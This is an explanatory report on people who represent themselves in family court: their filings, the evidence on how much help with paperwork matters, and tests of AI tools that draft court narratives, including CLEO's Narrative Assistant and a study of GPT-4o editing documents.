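# AI drafting help for people without lawyers in family court

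## Who goes to family court without a lawyer, and what do they have to write?

Family courts decide legal disputes between relatives and partners. They end marriages, divide property, set child support, settle where children live, and order abusive people to stay away from those they have hurt. In many places they also handle adoption and the removal of children from dangerous homes. The Ministry of Justice's *Family court* (2026) reports 270,853 new cases in England and Wales in 2025. For many people, a family case is their only contact with a court, and a great many of them have no lawyer, either by choice or because they cannot afford one. Courts call them self-represented litigants, pro se parties or litigants in person.

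Self-represented litigants have to write their own court papers, and AI tools now help them do it. Some people type their story into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Others use AI programs built for one court's forms. Either way, the draft usually reaches the judge without a lawyer having read it. How much that matters depends on what the papers have to contain and what a lawyer would have changed.

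### How many people have no lawyer, and why

The United States does not regularly count how many people go to family court without a lawyer. A counting method exists, but each court would have to customize its case management system to use it, according to the Self-Represented Litigation Network (SRLN, 2019). The nearest substitute is a National Center for State Courts (2018) study of 147,436 cases that closed between July 2016 and June 2017 in eleven large urban courts, about 8% of the country's domestic relations caseload. At least one party had no lawyer in 72% of these cases. Petitioners, who open a case, had a lawyer 42% of the time, and respondents, who answer it, had one 33% of the time.

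Those figures are almost ten years old and leave out rural courts. Colorado has much newer figures for the whole state. In the year to June 2026, neither side had a lawyer in 68% of its 31,415 domestic relations cases, and 76% of all parties had none, according to the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026). The share of cases with no lawyer ranged from 52% to 81% across judicial districts. Some people counted as having no lawyer will hire one later, while a party whose lawyer has quit is still counted as having one.

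About 64% of the cases in the National Center's sample were uncontested, and both sides were more likely to have lawyers when there was something to fight over. Many of the cases without lawyers must be divorces that nobody opposes, so it doesn't follow that three in four people fight a custody battle alone.

In England and Wales, the usual measure covers private law cases, which are mostly parents' disputes about their children. The New Law Journal's *Slight improvement in public family law resolution* (2026) reports that neither side had a lawyer in 49% of these cases in January to March 2026. Both sides had one in only 13%, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Latest family court statistics paint ‘stark picture’ of access to justice* (2026), so at least one side had no lawyer in 87%. The cause is a statute that took most family cases out of legal aid, the public funding that pays for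 lawyers, in April 2013. The Law Gazette put the share of cases with no lawyer on either side at around 17% at that time. Today's Family Lawyer's *Litigants in person in family courts* says that limited funding remains for issues of domestic or child abuse, with a strict means test.

Canada's newest official figure comes from Ciavaglia Burns's *Profile of family law cases in Canada, 2019/2020*, which found that 58% of family litigants represented themselves, continuing a rise since 2014/2015. Using 2012 figures, Justice Canada estimated that 40% to 57% of parties had no lawyer when they appeared in court, and that even more had none when the case opened. People are therefore most likely to write the opening papers without a lawyer.

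About a quarter of litigants in Australia's federal family court represent themselves, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. Western Australia has its own family court, where people without lawyers filed 72.8% of divorce applications, 42.4% of parenting-only applications and 19.1% of money-only applications, according to the court's *Annual Review 2025*.

Everywhere, the main reason people go to family court without a lawyer is that they can't afford one, and LSJ reports this for Australia. The National Center also lists other reasons. Some people could pay but don't think a lawyer would add enough to justify the price, and some believe lawyers make a separation more hostile than it needs to be.

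### What they have to write

Most family court papers are printed forms, with boxes for names, dates and ticks, and free-text spaces for the person's story. Salyzyn, Burkell and colleagues (2025), in *Court Form Accessibility*, explain that free text is much harder because a person can look up her address but has to compose an account of why a judge should give her what she wants. To do that well, she must already know what a judge can order. The researchers watched 19 students with no legal training fill in Form 8, the Ontario form that opens a case about children, support or property. Students who had the plain PDF wrote little in the free-text spaces, and some left them blank. One student could not tell whether the space was for facts, reasons or the history of the dispute. Several students also ticked the box claiming "costs" because they thought it meant moving expenses, when it means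 the legal costs of the case. These were undergraduates working with invented facts and nothing to lose, so a frightened parent would probably do worse.

Three filings matter most here, because people often need them quickly and because a judge may act on the words alone.

A protective order, which many courts call a restraining order, is a court order telling an abusive person to stay away from or stop harming another. The person who fears the abuse files the request, or a parent files for a child. The form has boxes for the two people's names and relationship, a description that lets police identify the other person, any guns, and the orders wanted, such as no contact, making the other person leave the home, or temporary custody. The petitioner also writes an account of the abuse. California's form, for example, has checkboxes and short answers for the date of the latest incident, witnesses,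 weapons, injuries and whether police came, followed by an open space for details. The petitioner normally signs under penalty of perjury, so the account is a sworn statement and knowingly lying in it is a crime.

A judge usually reads the request the same day or the next, and can grant a temporary (ex parte) order at one party's request before the other has had a chance to answer. The written account may be the only evidence for that decision. The next step is service, the formal delivery of the papers to the other person, often by a sheriff or police officer. At a hearing, commonly held within two or three weeks, both sides can speak and the judge decides whether to make a longer order. US states generally don't charge the petitioner for any of this.

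People in England and Wales applied for 36,376 domestic violence orders in 2025, a record, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026). It is harder to establish how many of them had a lawyer, because as of March 2026 the ministry had paused its series on representation in these cases. The 68% above does not cover restraining orders, because Colorado counts those in its county courts, together with debt and eviction cases.

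A parent, or sometimes a grandparent or another carer, files a custody petition. A parent who wants to change an existing order files a request, and in most US states must describe a substantial change in circumstances since the judge made the order. The forms have boxes for the family members and the arrangement wanted. In the commentary *3 Reforms To Help Pro Se Litigants Tackle Family Court Forms*, law professor Rogus (2025) complains that US forms leave room for only a perfunctory sketch of the dispute while requiring Social Security numbers, driver's license details and information about other court cases. Ontario's Form 8 has the opposite fault, with open spaces and two very general prompts, one of them for "details of the order that you want the court to make."

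Nearly every US state also requires a sworn statement of where the child has lived for the past five years, with whom, and what other cases concern the child, because those facts determine which state's court has power to decide the case. Filing fees can be hundreds of dollars, and Rogus notes that people applying to waive them must answer more questions about jobs, account balances and the income of other adults in the household.

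After filing, the applicant is responsible for serving the application on the other parent. In Western Australia, the court seals the accepted application and the applicant then serves the sealed copies. The other parent files a response, and mediation, temporary orders and perhaps a trial follow. Parenting cases in Western Australia that ended without a trial took a median of 66 weeks in 2025, and private law cases in England and Wales averaged 37 weeks. A poorly framed first document can therefore stay in the file for a year while the other side criticises it.

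Custody papers also often overlap with protective order requests. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia (2026) told a parliamentary committee that 86% of its parenting cases involve allegations of family violence. A parent may well swear to the same events on two forms, months apart, and the other side will compare them. In Western Australia, anyone who alleges that a child has suffered abuse must also file a separate notice with the details, and the court sends a copy to the child protection authority.

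An enforcement motion asks the court to make someone obey an existing custody or support order, often by finding that person in contempt. The typical filer is a parent who is not getting the time or money due under the order. The form has boxes for identifying the order and the remedy wanted, such as make-up time, payment of arrears or a contempt finding. In the free text, the filer should give the date of each breach and quote the exact words of the order that were violated. Courts commonly ask for this as a sworn statement.

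If the motion is in order, the judge or clerk sets a hearing and directs the other parent to appear and explain. Service rules tend to be strict, often requiring delivery by hand, because contempt can lead to a fine or jail. At the hearing, the judge considers whether the order was clear and whether the other parent knew of it and could have obeyed it.

One in five cases in the National Center's sample had been reopened because someone wanted an order changed or enforced, and the study estimates that about a quarter of new cases will eventually be reopened. Reopened cases were more often contested and more often involved children. Among them, both parties were less likely to have lawyers when there were minor children. A lawyer would be useful in these disputes, but by then parents seem to be no longer able or willing to pay for one.

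### Self-help centers and the rule against advice

Courts help people without lawyers mainly through self-help centers, which are court offices or websites that provide forms and information, but not advice. The National Center's study describes on-site staff, instruction packets, video tutorials, fillable and interactive forms, workshops and sessions with volunteer lawyers. No court offers all of these. Interactive forms and staff who guide people through a family case were less common in the places with higher incomes.

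The everyday rule is that court staff may explain how the court works but may not tell a person what to do. If a father wants to know how to change a custody order, a clerk can give him the right form and explain that he must serve it on the mother, because that is information. The clerk can't tell him whether to ask for sole custody or settle for every other weekend, because that would be advice. The court has to be neutral between him and the mother, who may need help from the same clerk. The legal test for what counts as advice is less clear than this rule.

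The rule leaves the free text largely untouched, since what to write there is mostly a question of what to do. Lawyers can't always help informally either. Rogus notes that in some places, a lawyer who ghostwrites a self-represented litigant's answers on a court form commits an ethical violation. Better forms would help, but they come slowly. The Daily Press' *Redesigned court forms aim to increase access in civil legal matters* (2026) reported that Michigan began its first major redesign since 1979 in July 2026, starting with small claims forms. Jefferson Coulter, a law professor whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Coulter on Courts Built for the Unrepresented* (2026), blames procedures designed for lawyers for procedural errors, delayed hearings and incomplete records. Coulter argues for self-help clinics as permanent infrastructure, but does not claim that they can replace full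 representation in every case.

### What a lawyer's review does

A lawyer's review of a draft before signing and filing it goes beyond grammar and consists of seven tasks. For a self-represented litigant, someone else does parts of a few of these tasks.

1. The lawyer chooses the right remedy and form. A mother who wants "custody papers" may need a protective order first, or may already hold an order that she only has to enforce. Self-help staff can explain what each form is for, but the choice is hers.

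2. The lawyer draws out missing facts. Clients leave out things that turn out to be decisive, such as a threat with a gun or a child who saw the assault. In protective order cases a domestic violence advocate sometimes helps with this. A guided interview, a program that asks set questions and puts the answers into a form by fixed rules, catches whatever its designers thought of. Otherwise the gaps stay until the judge notices them.

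3. The lawyer checks the facts against the evidence: messages, police reports, bank records, the calendar. Without a lawyer nobody does this except the litigant, until the other side does it in court.

4. The lawyer checks the law, including whether the statute covers these facts and whether the cases in the draft exist. Here the judge is the backstop, along with the other side's lawyer if there is one.

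5. The lawyer checks which court has power, what the deadlines are and how service must happen. Court clerks catch some of the mistakes, such as a missing signature or fee, and self-help staff can explain service. The judge finds the rest, often by postponing the hearing or dismissing the case.

6. The lawyer looks for harm in other proceedings. A woman who writes that she hit back has made a sworn admission that a prosecutor can use. If a judge finds that a non-citizen broke a protective order, that can be a ground for deportation from the United States, which matters a great deal to a spouse who lives on his income. As a rule nobody does this for a person without a lawyer.

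7. The lawyer takes responsibility by signing. In US courts a lawyer's signature generally certifies that there was a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and a careless one can bring a penalty. The self-represented litigant signs alone, often under penalty of perjury, whoever or whatever wrote the words.

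## What does help with the paperwork change for people without lawyers?

Volunteer lawyers, domestic violence advocates and guided interviews have long handled parts of the paperwork for people who represent themselves, and researchers have measured some of the effects. None of the help they studied involved AI, but the results give an idea of how much people gain when they don't have to prepare court papers alone.

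Help with the paperwork can change whether a person files at all, whether the court accepts the papers rather than rejecting or delaying them over a defect, and whether the person gets the order. Improving one of these outcomes doesn't necessarily improve the others. A tool might double the number of filings without making judges any more likely to grant the orders, and a petitioner with faultless papers can still lose if the judge believes the other side.

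### Filing at all

The strongest evidence on filing is a randomized trial in Philadelphia. *Trapped in Marriage* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2018) followed 311 residents who had asked a charity, Philadelphia VIP, for a free lawyer to help them get a divorce. Most had no earnings. The charity had too few volunteers for everyone, so the researchers used a computer to choose at random. Staff tried to find a volunteer lawyer for 74 people, and 88% of them got one. The other 237 got self-help materials, an offer to answer questions by phone and, if they qualified, a referral to a lawyer with reduced fees.

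The researchers then searched court records for two of the three outcomes: who had filed for divorce within 18 months, and who had obtained one within three years. In Philadelphia's own court, 54.1% of the lawyer group had a case on file, against 13.9% of the others. After three years, 45.9% of the lawyer group were divorced, against 8.9% of the others. *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, 2021), the peer-reviewed version, reports the divorce figures as 46% and 9%.

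Many people without a lawyer avoided the Philadelphia court by filing in two rural counties, Cameron and Potter, which handled agreed divorces by mail for less than $90. These were legally the wrong courts, so an objection from the other spouse would end the case and waste the fee, and they didn't waive fees for outsiders. Even so, 51 of the 56 filings the researchers found there came from the group that got only self-help. With these two counties and four suburban ones included, the gap narrows to 60.8% against 36.3% for filing and 50.0% against 25.3% for divorce. A simpler procedure evidently helped some people who could not get through the Philadelphia one. But only 12 of the 237 got divorced with neither a lawyer nor a spouse who opened the case, and only one of those 12 did it in Philadelphia.

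The volunteer lawyers mostly filled out uncontested forms, made sure the other spouse received them and kept the case moving, which is close to the work people now give to chatbots. In the 45 cases the lawyers filed, the researchers found one live hearing, and the other spouse had a lawyer in only three cases.

A chatbot is unlikely to produce the same gain. The comparison group already had written instructions and someone to call, and most of them still didn't file. Greiner and colleagues trace this to waiting periods, limited opening hours and paperwork that sometimes required a photocopier or a typewriter. A chatbot can draft a complaint and explain the next step, but the litigant still has to make the copies, mail the notice and come back weeks later. The Philadelphia gap is probably the most that drafting help could add in a simple case, and it may not carry over to a custody dispute,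 where the other parent is trying to win.

Some weaker evidence also suggests that easier forms lead more people to file. Requests for protective orders in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, rose 26% from 2022 to 2023, according to GeekWire's *Seattle-area portal helps domestic violence survivors and others safely apply for protection*. County officials attributed the rise to a state law that simplified the petition process starting in July 2022. This is a before-and-after comparison in one county, so other causes may have contributed.

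### Getting the papers accepted

Researchers know least about whether courts accept the papers. The Philadelphia trial measured the steps before and after acceptance, but *Trapped in Marriage* describes how papers went wrong at this stage. Clerks checked the final documents, and sending an original where the court wanted a copy could delay the case. After a major mistake, the litigant had to complete a new notice, mail it to the other spouse and wait another twenty days. After a minor one, she got a form letter or sometimes nothing, in which case she had to call and ask why no decree had arrived. If she missed a step, the court neither dismissed the case nor moved it forward, and the researchers found several files stalled this way.

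Some rejections come from the design of the forms, and a court can prevent them without a drafting tool. Drake, Neidhardt and Leary (2022) explain in *Protection Orders*, an audit for King County, that the Washington law created a single form for nearly all types of protective order and stopped judges from dismissing a petition because the person had asked for the wrong type.

Guided interviews are meant to prevent the remaining mistakes. The Ontario study in which students struggled with the plain PDF of Form 8 also tested a free guided interview for the form, built by the nonprofit Community Legal Education Ontario. Working with the nonprofit, researchers including a University of Ottawa team gave some of the 19 students the PDF and others the interview. They randomly assigned each student an invented family situation and had them think aloud as they worked.

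The interview removed several sources of confusion. Students could click on a definition of "costs", a term PDF users had misunderstood. The interview didn't show them the section that only the court clerk fills in, which PDF users had tried to complete. It asked for "your information" and "your partner's information", so students didn't have to work out who was the applicant and who was the respondent. Students who chose child support got twelve smaller questions, on matters such as income and the date payments should start, which generally led them to give more detail than PDF users did.

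Students still found free-text answers hard to write. One who used the interview wondered "am I filling in too little or too much?" and another wasn't sure whether what they had written was legally correct. Some legal terms remained unclear even with a definition. One student read the explanation of prejudgment interest and still didn't know what it was. The researchers think that better design can't remove all of this difficulty, because the right answer differs from person to person.

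In real use between September 2019 and June 2020, 1,162 new users exited the interview properly, and 927 of them (80%) finished the form, 607 in one sitting. The true completion rate must be lower, because the data leave out everyone who just closed the browser, probably including the most frustrated users. Among those who finished in several sittings, 89% had stopped at the section about their claims, where they had to start explaining. One user wrote about describing their caregiving, "I'm not sure what kinds of things to write."

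The study measured whether people could finish the form, which comes before any of the three outcomes. Someone may complete the form and never file it, or file it and fail to convince a judge. Still, the study identifies the gap that AI might fill. Guided interviews handle boxes, definitions and irrelevant questions well, while a general chatbot is particularly good at turning a rambling account into paragraphs, though those paragraphs may be wrong.

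### Getting the order

For protective orders, the best comparison comes from the same King County audit. Drake and colleagues analyzed 20,294 cases filed from January 2016 to June 2021. Only 9% of petitioners had a lawyer, and they were 1.6 times more likely to get a full order, the longer one that follows a hearing. In a smaller set of 4,199 domestic violence cases, petitioners who had an advocate's help with the filing were 1.3 times more likely to get a full order than petitioners with no advocate. The auditors controlled for the type of order and the petitioner's demographics, among other things.

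These ratios are easy to misread as probability ratios. The auditors used logistic regression, which normally produces odds ratios. If 1.6 is an odds ratio, a petitioner with a 35% chance alone would have about a 46% chance with a lawyer, not 56%.

The auditors rightly present the figures as correlation, not causation. People with lawyers may have had stronger cases to begin with. A lawyer with time for one more client may well choose a woman with photographs and a police report over a woman with only her word. Someone determined enough to track down an advocate is probably also more likely to turn up at the second hearing, and in King County a judge may dismiss the case of a petitioner who doesn't. Statistical controls for age or race can't remove these differences. The comparison can also understate what advocates achieve, if they spend most of their time on the people in the worst trouble.

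Random assignment solves this because chance decides who gets help, so the Philadelphia figures deserve more weight than the King County ones. In the Philadelphia data, spouses who had already filed for divorce earned $1,231 more a month than spouses who had not, which suggests how much people who reach a court can differ from those who do not.

Figures without a comparison group are weaker evidence still. Counsel for Justice's *Domestic Violence Project* describes a Los Angeles clinic where volunteer lawyers and law students help people prepare restraining order requests, which often run close to 100 pages. Of the 1,692 people it helped in 2025, 93% got a temporary order and 28% got a long-term order at their first hearing. In King County, Washington, 78% of all petitioners in 2020 and the first half of 2021 got a temporary order and 35% eventually got a full one. These differences don't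 show that the clinic improves people's chances of a temporary order or reduces their chances of a long-term one, because the two states have different laws, the clinic's clients are people who managed to reach a clinic, and cases often continue past the first hearing.

Most King County petitioners who lost did so after the initial hearing. Judges denied or dismissed 20% of petitions at that hearing and 45% at the full hearing. Some of these petitioners had dropped out, and advocates told the auditors that it's hard to know whether they did so freely or under pressure from the respondent. Others had trouble getting the respondent served. The auditors watched 68 full hearings, and 42 of them ended in a postponement, half of those because nobody had yet served the respondent. Better writing wouldn't help with either problem, except that a good petition gives the police a usable address and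 description of the respondent.

A study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that the auditors cite associated a full order with 80% less police-reported violence by the respondent in the following year, while temporary orders may protect less. This is again a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat a temporary order as enough.

### The forms and portals people already use

Free form-filling tools without AI already operate on a large scale. The biggest in the United States is LawHelp Interactive, where legal aid groups and courts publish guided interviews. It helps more than a million Americans a year, according to LawNext's *Pro Bono Net, the A2J Technology Pioneer, Rebrands as Scale Justice* (2026). In 2020, people started 1,069,826 interviews and produced 710,378 documents, according to Pro Bono Net, the nonprofit that runs the platform and is now called Scale Justice.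 Its *Getting Started* page puts the 2021 total at more than a million document packages. Pro Bono Net's *LawHelp Interactive Empowering Domestic Violence Survivors* (2024) reports more than 68,800 packages for domestic violence survivors in a single year. People also use state sites, including Michigan Legal Help, whose do-it-yourself tools were used 153,435 times in 2024, according to its *MLH 2024 Annual Report*.

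About a third of the interviews in 2020 did not end in a document. The Legal Aid Society of Hawaii's *Hawaii Final Report* (2017) gave a lower completion rate of 59% for its own interviews, slightly above a national average of 56%. Not all unfinished interviews are failures, because some people must have been looking around or found that they had the wrong form. People may also finish a document without filing it. New York's program for domestic violence petitions is unusual in counting filings, and it had more than 9,300 in 2020.

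Online portals for protective orders are meant to close that gap. King County's prosecutor launched one with Microsoft in June 2024. It is a guided interview on a phone or computer, and staff advocates can help. GeekWire reported an average of 17 users a day, and KIRO 7's *Over 3,200 survivors use King County's new protection order portal* put the total at more than 3,200. Before the pandemic, petitioners had to make several trips to a courthouse.

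Petitioners can't use the portal to renew, change or end an order, and still have to go in person. Completing the forms also doesn't file them, and King County's *Civil Protection Orders* page warns users that they must take another step to get the petition to the court. A frightened person who closes the browser after the last question could wrongly believe she has asked a judge for protection.

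Wisconsin's newer portal lets petitioners generate the standard forms and submit them to the court through one electronic filing account, according to the Wisconsin Court System (2026), which began the pilot in July. The pilot covers eight counties, including Milwaukee and Dane, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *Wisconsin pilots online domestic abuse filing portal* (2026). Vermont has kept filing separate but made it easier to get human help. Its guided interview replaces four forms, and the petitioner can send a link to an advocate so they can finish the papers together, according to VTLawHelp's *VTCourtForms*.

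### Weighing the gain against the errors

Glover (2025), in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools*, argues that AI drafting help should be judged by whether a person is more likely to complete and file a form successfully with it than with only a PDF. Glover works on such tools at Suffolk University's law school in Boston. Lawyers tend to compare an AI draft with a lawyer's work, which usually makes the draft look bad, and Glover considers this the wrong comparison. Legal aid groups that receive federal funds turn away at least half of the people who ask for help, and more than 60% in Boston.

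That seems right for people who have no better option, but it is not right for everyone. Advocates in King County gave about two thirds of domestic violence petitioners some help, though sometimes only a reminder call. A person who skips the advocate because a chatbot has already written the petition may end up worse off.

For the rest, the alternative to an AI draft is a worse draft or no filing. The comparison can be written as a simple sum:

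net gain = (extra orders × value of an order) − (extra harmful errors × harm of an error)

A harmful error here is a mistake that leaves the person worse off than if she had never filed, such as a sworn detail that the other side disproves and then uses against her in the custody case. A mistake that only loses her the order is already counted in the sum as an order she didn't get.

Suppose that 1,000 people need an order and have no lawyer. Every number in this table is invented, to show how the sum works.

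| Invented numbers | No help | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| People who file | 400 | 600 |
| Papers the court accepts | 300 | 510 |
| People who get the order | 120 | 204 |
| People who suffer a harmful error | 20 | 60 |

With AI, more people file, and the court accepts 85% of the papers instead of 75%. Judges grant 40% of the accepted requests in both columns, so the comparison doesn't count any gain from AI drafts being more persuasive. Harmful errors affect 10% of filers with AI. They also affect 5% of filers without it, because people make mistakes on their own.

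AI therefore brings 84 extra orders and 40 extra harmful errors. If an error does as much harm as an order does good, the net gain is worth 44 orders. If an error does five times as much harm, the net loss is worth 116 orders. Gains and losses are equal when an error does 2.1 times as much harm as an order does good (84 divided by 40).

The average doesn't show that the same tool, with the same error rate, can be worth using for people who would otherwise give up but not for people who would have filed alone. Of the 600 people who file with AI, 400 would have filed anyway. AI gets them 16 more orders, because more of their filings are accepted, but also 20 more harmful errors, so they are worse off on balance if an error is more than 0.8 times as bad as an order is good. The other 200 would never have filed without AI. They get 68 orders and 20 harmful errors, so they are better off unless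 an error is more than 3.4 times as bad as an order is good.

The sum assumes that all 1,000 people should get the order, but some requests are unfounded, and helping those succeed harms the person on the other side, who may lose his home or time with his children. It also counts every error equally, although failing to mention a gun is more serious than leaving out a date.

The error rate matters as much as the harm each error does. If a review caught half of the harmful errors in AI drafts before filing, the number of people who suffer one would fall from 60 to 30. Thirty is only 10 more than with no help, so AI would be worth using as long as an error was less than 8.4 times as bad as an order is good.

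## How do AI tools built for court forms work, and what have tests found?

Most AI tools built for court forms add a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to a guided interview. The interview still fills in the boxes, and the model turns the person's answers into the written account. Lauritsen and Westermann (2026) note in *In With the Old* that software has assembled legal documents from people's answers since the 1980s. Because the language model is the new part, most of the testing concerns how it handles the facts people give it.

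Two kinds of error recur. An omission leaves out a fact the person gave, and an embellishment adds a detail or consequence the person did not state. Both can be hard to notice in smooth, well-organized prose. Comparing the draft with the person's answers won't reveal facts they never mentioned, which are gaps in the interview.

### From the first question to the filed form

A complete tool would work in seven steps, but none of the tools in this section yet offers the public all seven for a family case.

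1. The person goes through a guided interview. Rules that lawyers and designers wrote in advance decide which question comes next, so someone without children never sees the questions about child support.

2. The program stores each answer as a separate fact with its own label, such as the child's date of birth or the date of the latest incident.

3. Fixed rules copy the facts into the boxes of the form. The date of birth goes into the same box every time. If a rule is wrong, it is wrong for everyone, which makes the mistake easy to find and fix once.

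4. The language model receives the facts that belong in the story, with instructions about what a judge needs to know, and drafts the narrative.

5. A checker compares the draft with a list of what this kind of request has to show, and asks the person about anything missing. The program adds the new answers to the stored facts, and the draft changes accordingly.

6. The program marks what the model added, removed or reworded, and the person accepts or corrects each change.

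7. The person prints, signs and files the papers, or sends them to the court electronically. Electronic filing needs a connection to each court's own system, so many tools stop at a finished document, as King County's protective order portal does.

The model writes only the narrative, because most boxes on the form have one right answer. A language model can word the same facts differently each time it runs, which is harmless in a paragraph about a child's school but could make a case number wrong. Lauritsen and Westermann also consider form software the better tool for producing an error-free court form.

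Court form tools should also keep the model from writing legal arguments and citations. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a Stanford course in which five student teams built prototypes with three legal aid organizations from January to June 2026. The cases concerned housing and criminal records, not families, but one task was very close to writing a family court affidavit. The tool helped tenants who had lost an eviction case by missing a deadline to write a sworn declaration explaining why, so that a judge might reopen the case. The team put every legal argument and citation into templates for attorneys to review, and the program could only choose among them. A tenant could lose her home over a fabricated citation in a sworn filing. The model wrote only the tenant's story, and each sentence had to trace back to a fact she had given or a document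 she had uploaded.

Rules also protect privacy, because they can put a name, an address and a bank balance into a form without sending them to an AI company. A person's story is harder to anonymize. In *Generative AI* (2025), a progress report on an Ontario project, Bornmann, Hills and colleagues give the example of the only English teacher in a small town, whom anyone there could identify without a name. They want to mask personal details before the text reaches the model and restore them afterwards, but concede that perfect anonymity may be impossible for long narratives.

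Fixed rules also have limits when the input is messy. Another Stanford team first tried to spot legal defects in eviction notices with software that matched patterns in the text, but its accuracy stalled at around 20%. A language model did better once the team specified, for each defect, when to flag it and which words of the notice to quote as evidence. Tools should probably use rules for anything with a fixed answer and a model for free text, and show a source for whatever the model writes.

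### Ontario's Narrative Assistant

Community Legal Education Ontario (CLEO), the nonprofit that made the Form 8 interview, has done the work closest to family court. Its interviews, called Guided Pathways, already use fixed rules to produce affidavits. These affidavits can be correct and still read badly, because the rules group the answers by topic, lose the order of events and give a minor complaint as much weight as a serious one. The Narrative Assistant, a prototype, rewrites these affidavits. CLEO built it with McGill University's law faculty, the Montreal Cyberjustice Laboratory and a consultancy. Bornmann and colleagues describe the work from October 2024 to August 2025.

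The project started with emergency family motions, in which a parent asks the court for an urgent order. The parent's account of events matters a great deal in these motions, and the interview already supplied well-structured answers. The project later added small claims and peace bonds (orders a person can seek against someone they fear).

The team ran more than 300 tests on the family and small claims interviews, none of them for a real case. Some tests used invented affidavits modeled on anonymized real ones. In others, students typed made-up stories into the interview, sometimes misspelling words or answering "I don't know" to imitate real users. Testers compared each AI version line by line with a benchmark affidavit and scored it on five criteria, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

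| Criterion | What earns 0.25 | What earns 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Sections out of order, or a story that is hard to follow | Good order, with a better flow of information |
| Accuracy | One or two major errors, such as a wrong name | Every claim agrees with the benchmark |
| Argumentative strength | Some incidents, barely developed | Strong supporting details |
| Clarity | Disjointed or overcomplicated wording | Clear, concise wording |
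| Omissions | One key fact missing or unclear, or a major gap in context | Every relevant detail, properly explained |

Bornmann and colleagues found that the AI versions were consistently clearer, better organized and more persuasive than those made by rules alone. The model did best when it had detailed interview answers and some legal context. For example, it emphasized the right details when the team told it what courts treat as urgent.

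The model still sometimes omitted or misstated an important fact, even after the team rewrote its instructions to require every relevant detail. The progress report gives no error rates, so it's unclear how often this happened. A high average score can also hide such an error. An affidavit with perfect marks on four criteria and 0.25 on a fifth for omitting a key fact would still average 0.85. A Stanford team that built a telephone intake system for tenants concluded that failures of this sort should be graded pass or fail, separately from the average.

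The project also reports that it "effectively eliminated hallucinations", meaning facts that a model makes up. But Bornmann and colleagues write that sparse answers lead the model to infer facts or add inaccurate context. Both statements can be true only if "hallucination" means something quite flagrant. The problem with sparse answers is worrying because the people who write least may need the most help.

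Two other limits come from the design of the tests. The benchmark contains what someone had already put into an affidavit, so the scores can show whether a fact was lost but not whether the interview failed to draw one out. Also, the people who found the new versions more persuasive were the project's own staff and law students, not judges.

#### Questions and highlighted changes

When facts are missing, CLEO displays follow-up questions from three checkers. The Claim Checker covers what the law requires for the user's type of request, the Story Checker covers gaps in her account, and the Evidence Checker covers missing proof. She might get a question about when a key event happened or how it affected her, and she then makes the change in her own words. This keeps the story hers and keeps the tool further from giving legal advice.

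Reviewers read about 80 of these questions in one round and about 60 in another. They considered all of them safe enough, but marked a few down for an insensitive tone, doubtful relevance or slightly leading wording. Leading questions deserve the most care, because a question such as "Were you afraid for your son's life?" suggests an answer that the parent would then swear to. The Claim Checker produced the best questions, and CLEO postponed the Evidence Checker.

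The Highlight Changes feature covers step six by marking and explaining each edit, addition and removal. Testers thought it promising, but Bornmann and colleagues say it still needs to get better at detecting omissions. Omissions are harder for users to catch on their own, because they can see an added sentence on the page but must remember what they typed to notice that a fact is missing.

Because people can't read thousands of drafts, the team tried having a second AI grade them. The AI graders scored more generously than people did, and revised criteria and instructions have narrowed the difference but not closed it. Human scoring also needed work, including more than twenty rounds in which testers compared their scores to make them consistent. If the automatic check is too lenient, a person using the tool at home has to catch the remaining errors herself, without the testers' help or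 practice.

#### Where the project stands

CLEO said it would have to rebuild the Narrative Assistant inside its live system and complete a privacy and security assessment before the public could use it. In August 2026, CLEO still listed the work as a research project. Its new products still use the older method. In September, *New Guided Pathway for motions in Small Claims Court* (Poliszczuk, 2026) announced a free interview that fills out a notice of motion and supporting affidavit. A parent who files an emergency motion in Ontario in late 2026 can use the interview but apparently not the AI.

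A separate trial may show how much the interview achieves by itself. CLEO is randomly assigning people to complete court forms with either Guided Pathways or blank PDFs, and comparing the quality of the forms. In July 2026, it was recruiting people who needed to complete Form 8, and offered up to two hours of a family lawyer's help to those who finished (CLEO, 2026). The participants have real cases, but the trial doesn't test the Narrative Assistant.

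### How a model changes what it should only repair

Lauritsen and Westermann tested a small version of steps four and five to see whether a language model could identify what was missing from a draft, generate questions about it and write a corrected document. The three document types were a tenant's complaint to a landlord, a sales contract and an employment contract. For each, they wrote instructions and five flawed drafts, most of which lacked required information. The model generated questions, the researchers answered them, and the model wrote the final text.

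The employment contract was the strictest task. Its wording was fixed except for five slots. One slot was a yes-or-no choice that determined whether a section about seminar days appeared.

| Document | Questions covered everything missing | Final text followed the instructions | No invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's complaint | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sale contract | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
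| Employment contract | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The test used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date, and five drafts per type was a small sample. Newer models would almost certainly follow the template more often, but this model's failures still show what designers have to guard against.

In the employment contracts, the model asked about the start date and the number of seminar days and then changed them, though both were fixed text. It also got the yes-or-no section wrong once. Fixed rules don't make these errors, so the model should not be able to change a court form's printed wording or boxes.

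The perfect scores in the last column depend on a generous definition, under which Lauritsen and Westermann counted something as invented only if it was an entirely new fact. One tenant's draft said that a leak had ruined his computer. The model added that the computer was essential to his personal and professional life and that he had suffered financial loss. The researchers did not count this as a hallucination, because a model can usefully argue a case, but they acknowledge that it can be seen as an embellishment. The addition would probably do no harm in a letter to a landlord, but in a sworn statement the tenant would be declaring under penalty of perjury that he used the computer for work, and the other side could question him about that work.

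Although its instructions limited it to questions about listed items, the model also generated questions about how the tenant had contacted the landlord and whether the landlord had replied. Those were good questions. In one sale contract, however, it used the delivery date as the sale date without prompting the user to confirm it. A similar mistake in a custody case could record the day a mother learned of an injury as the day it happened.

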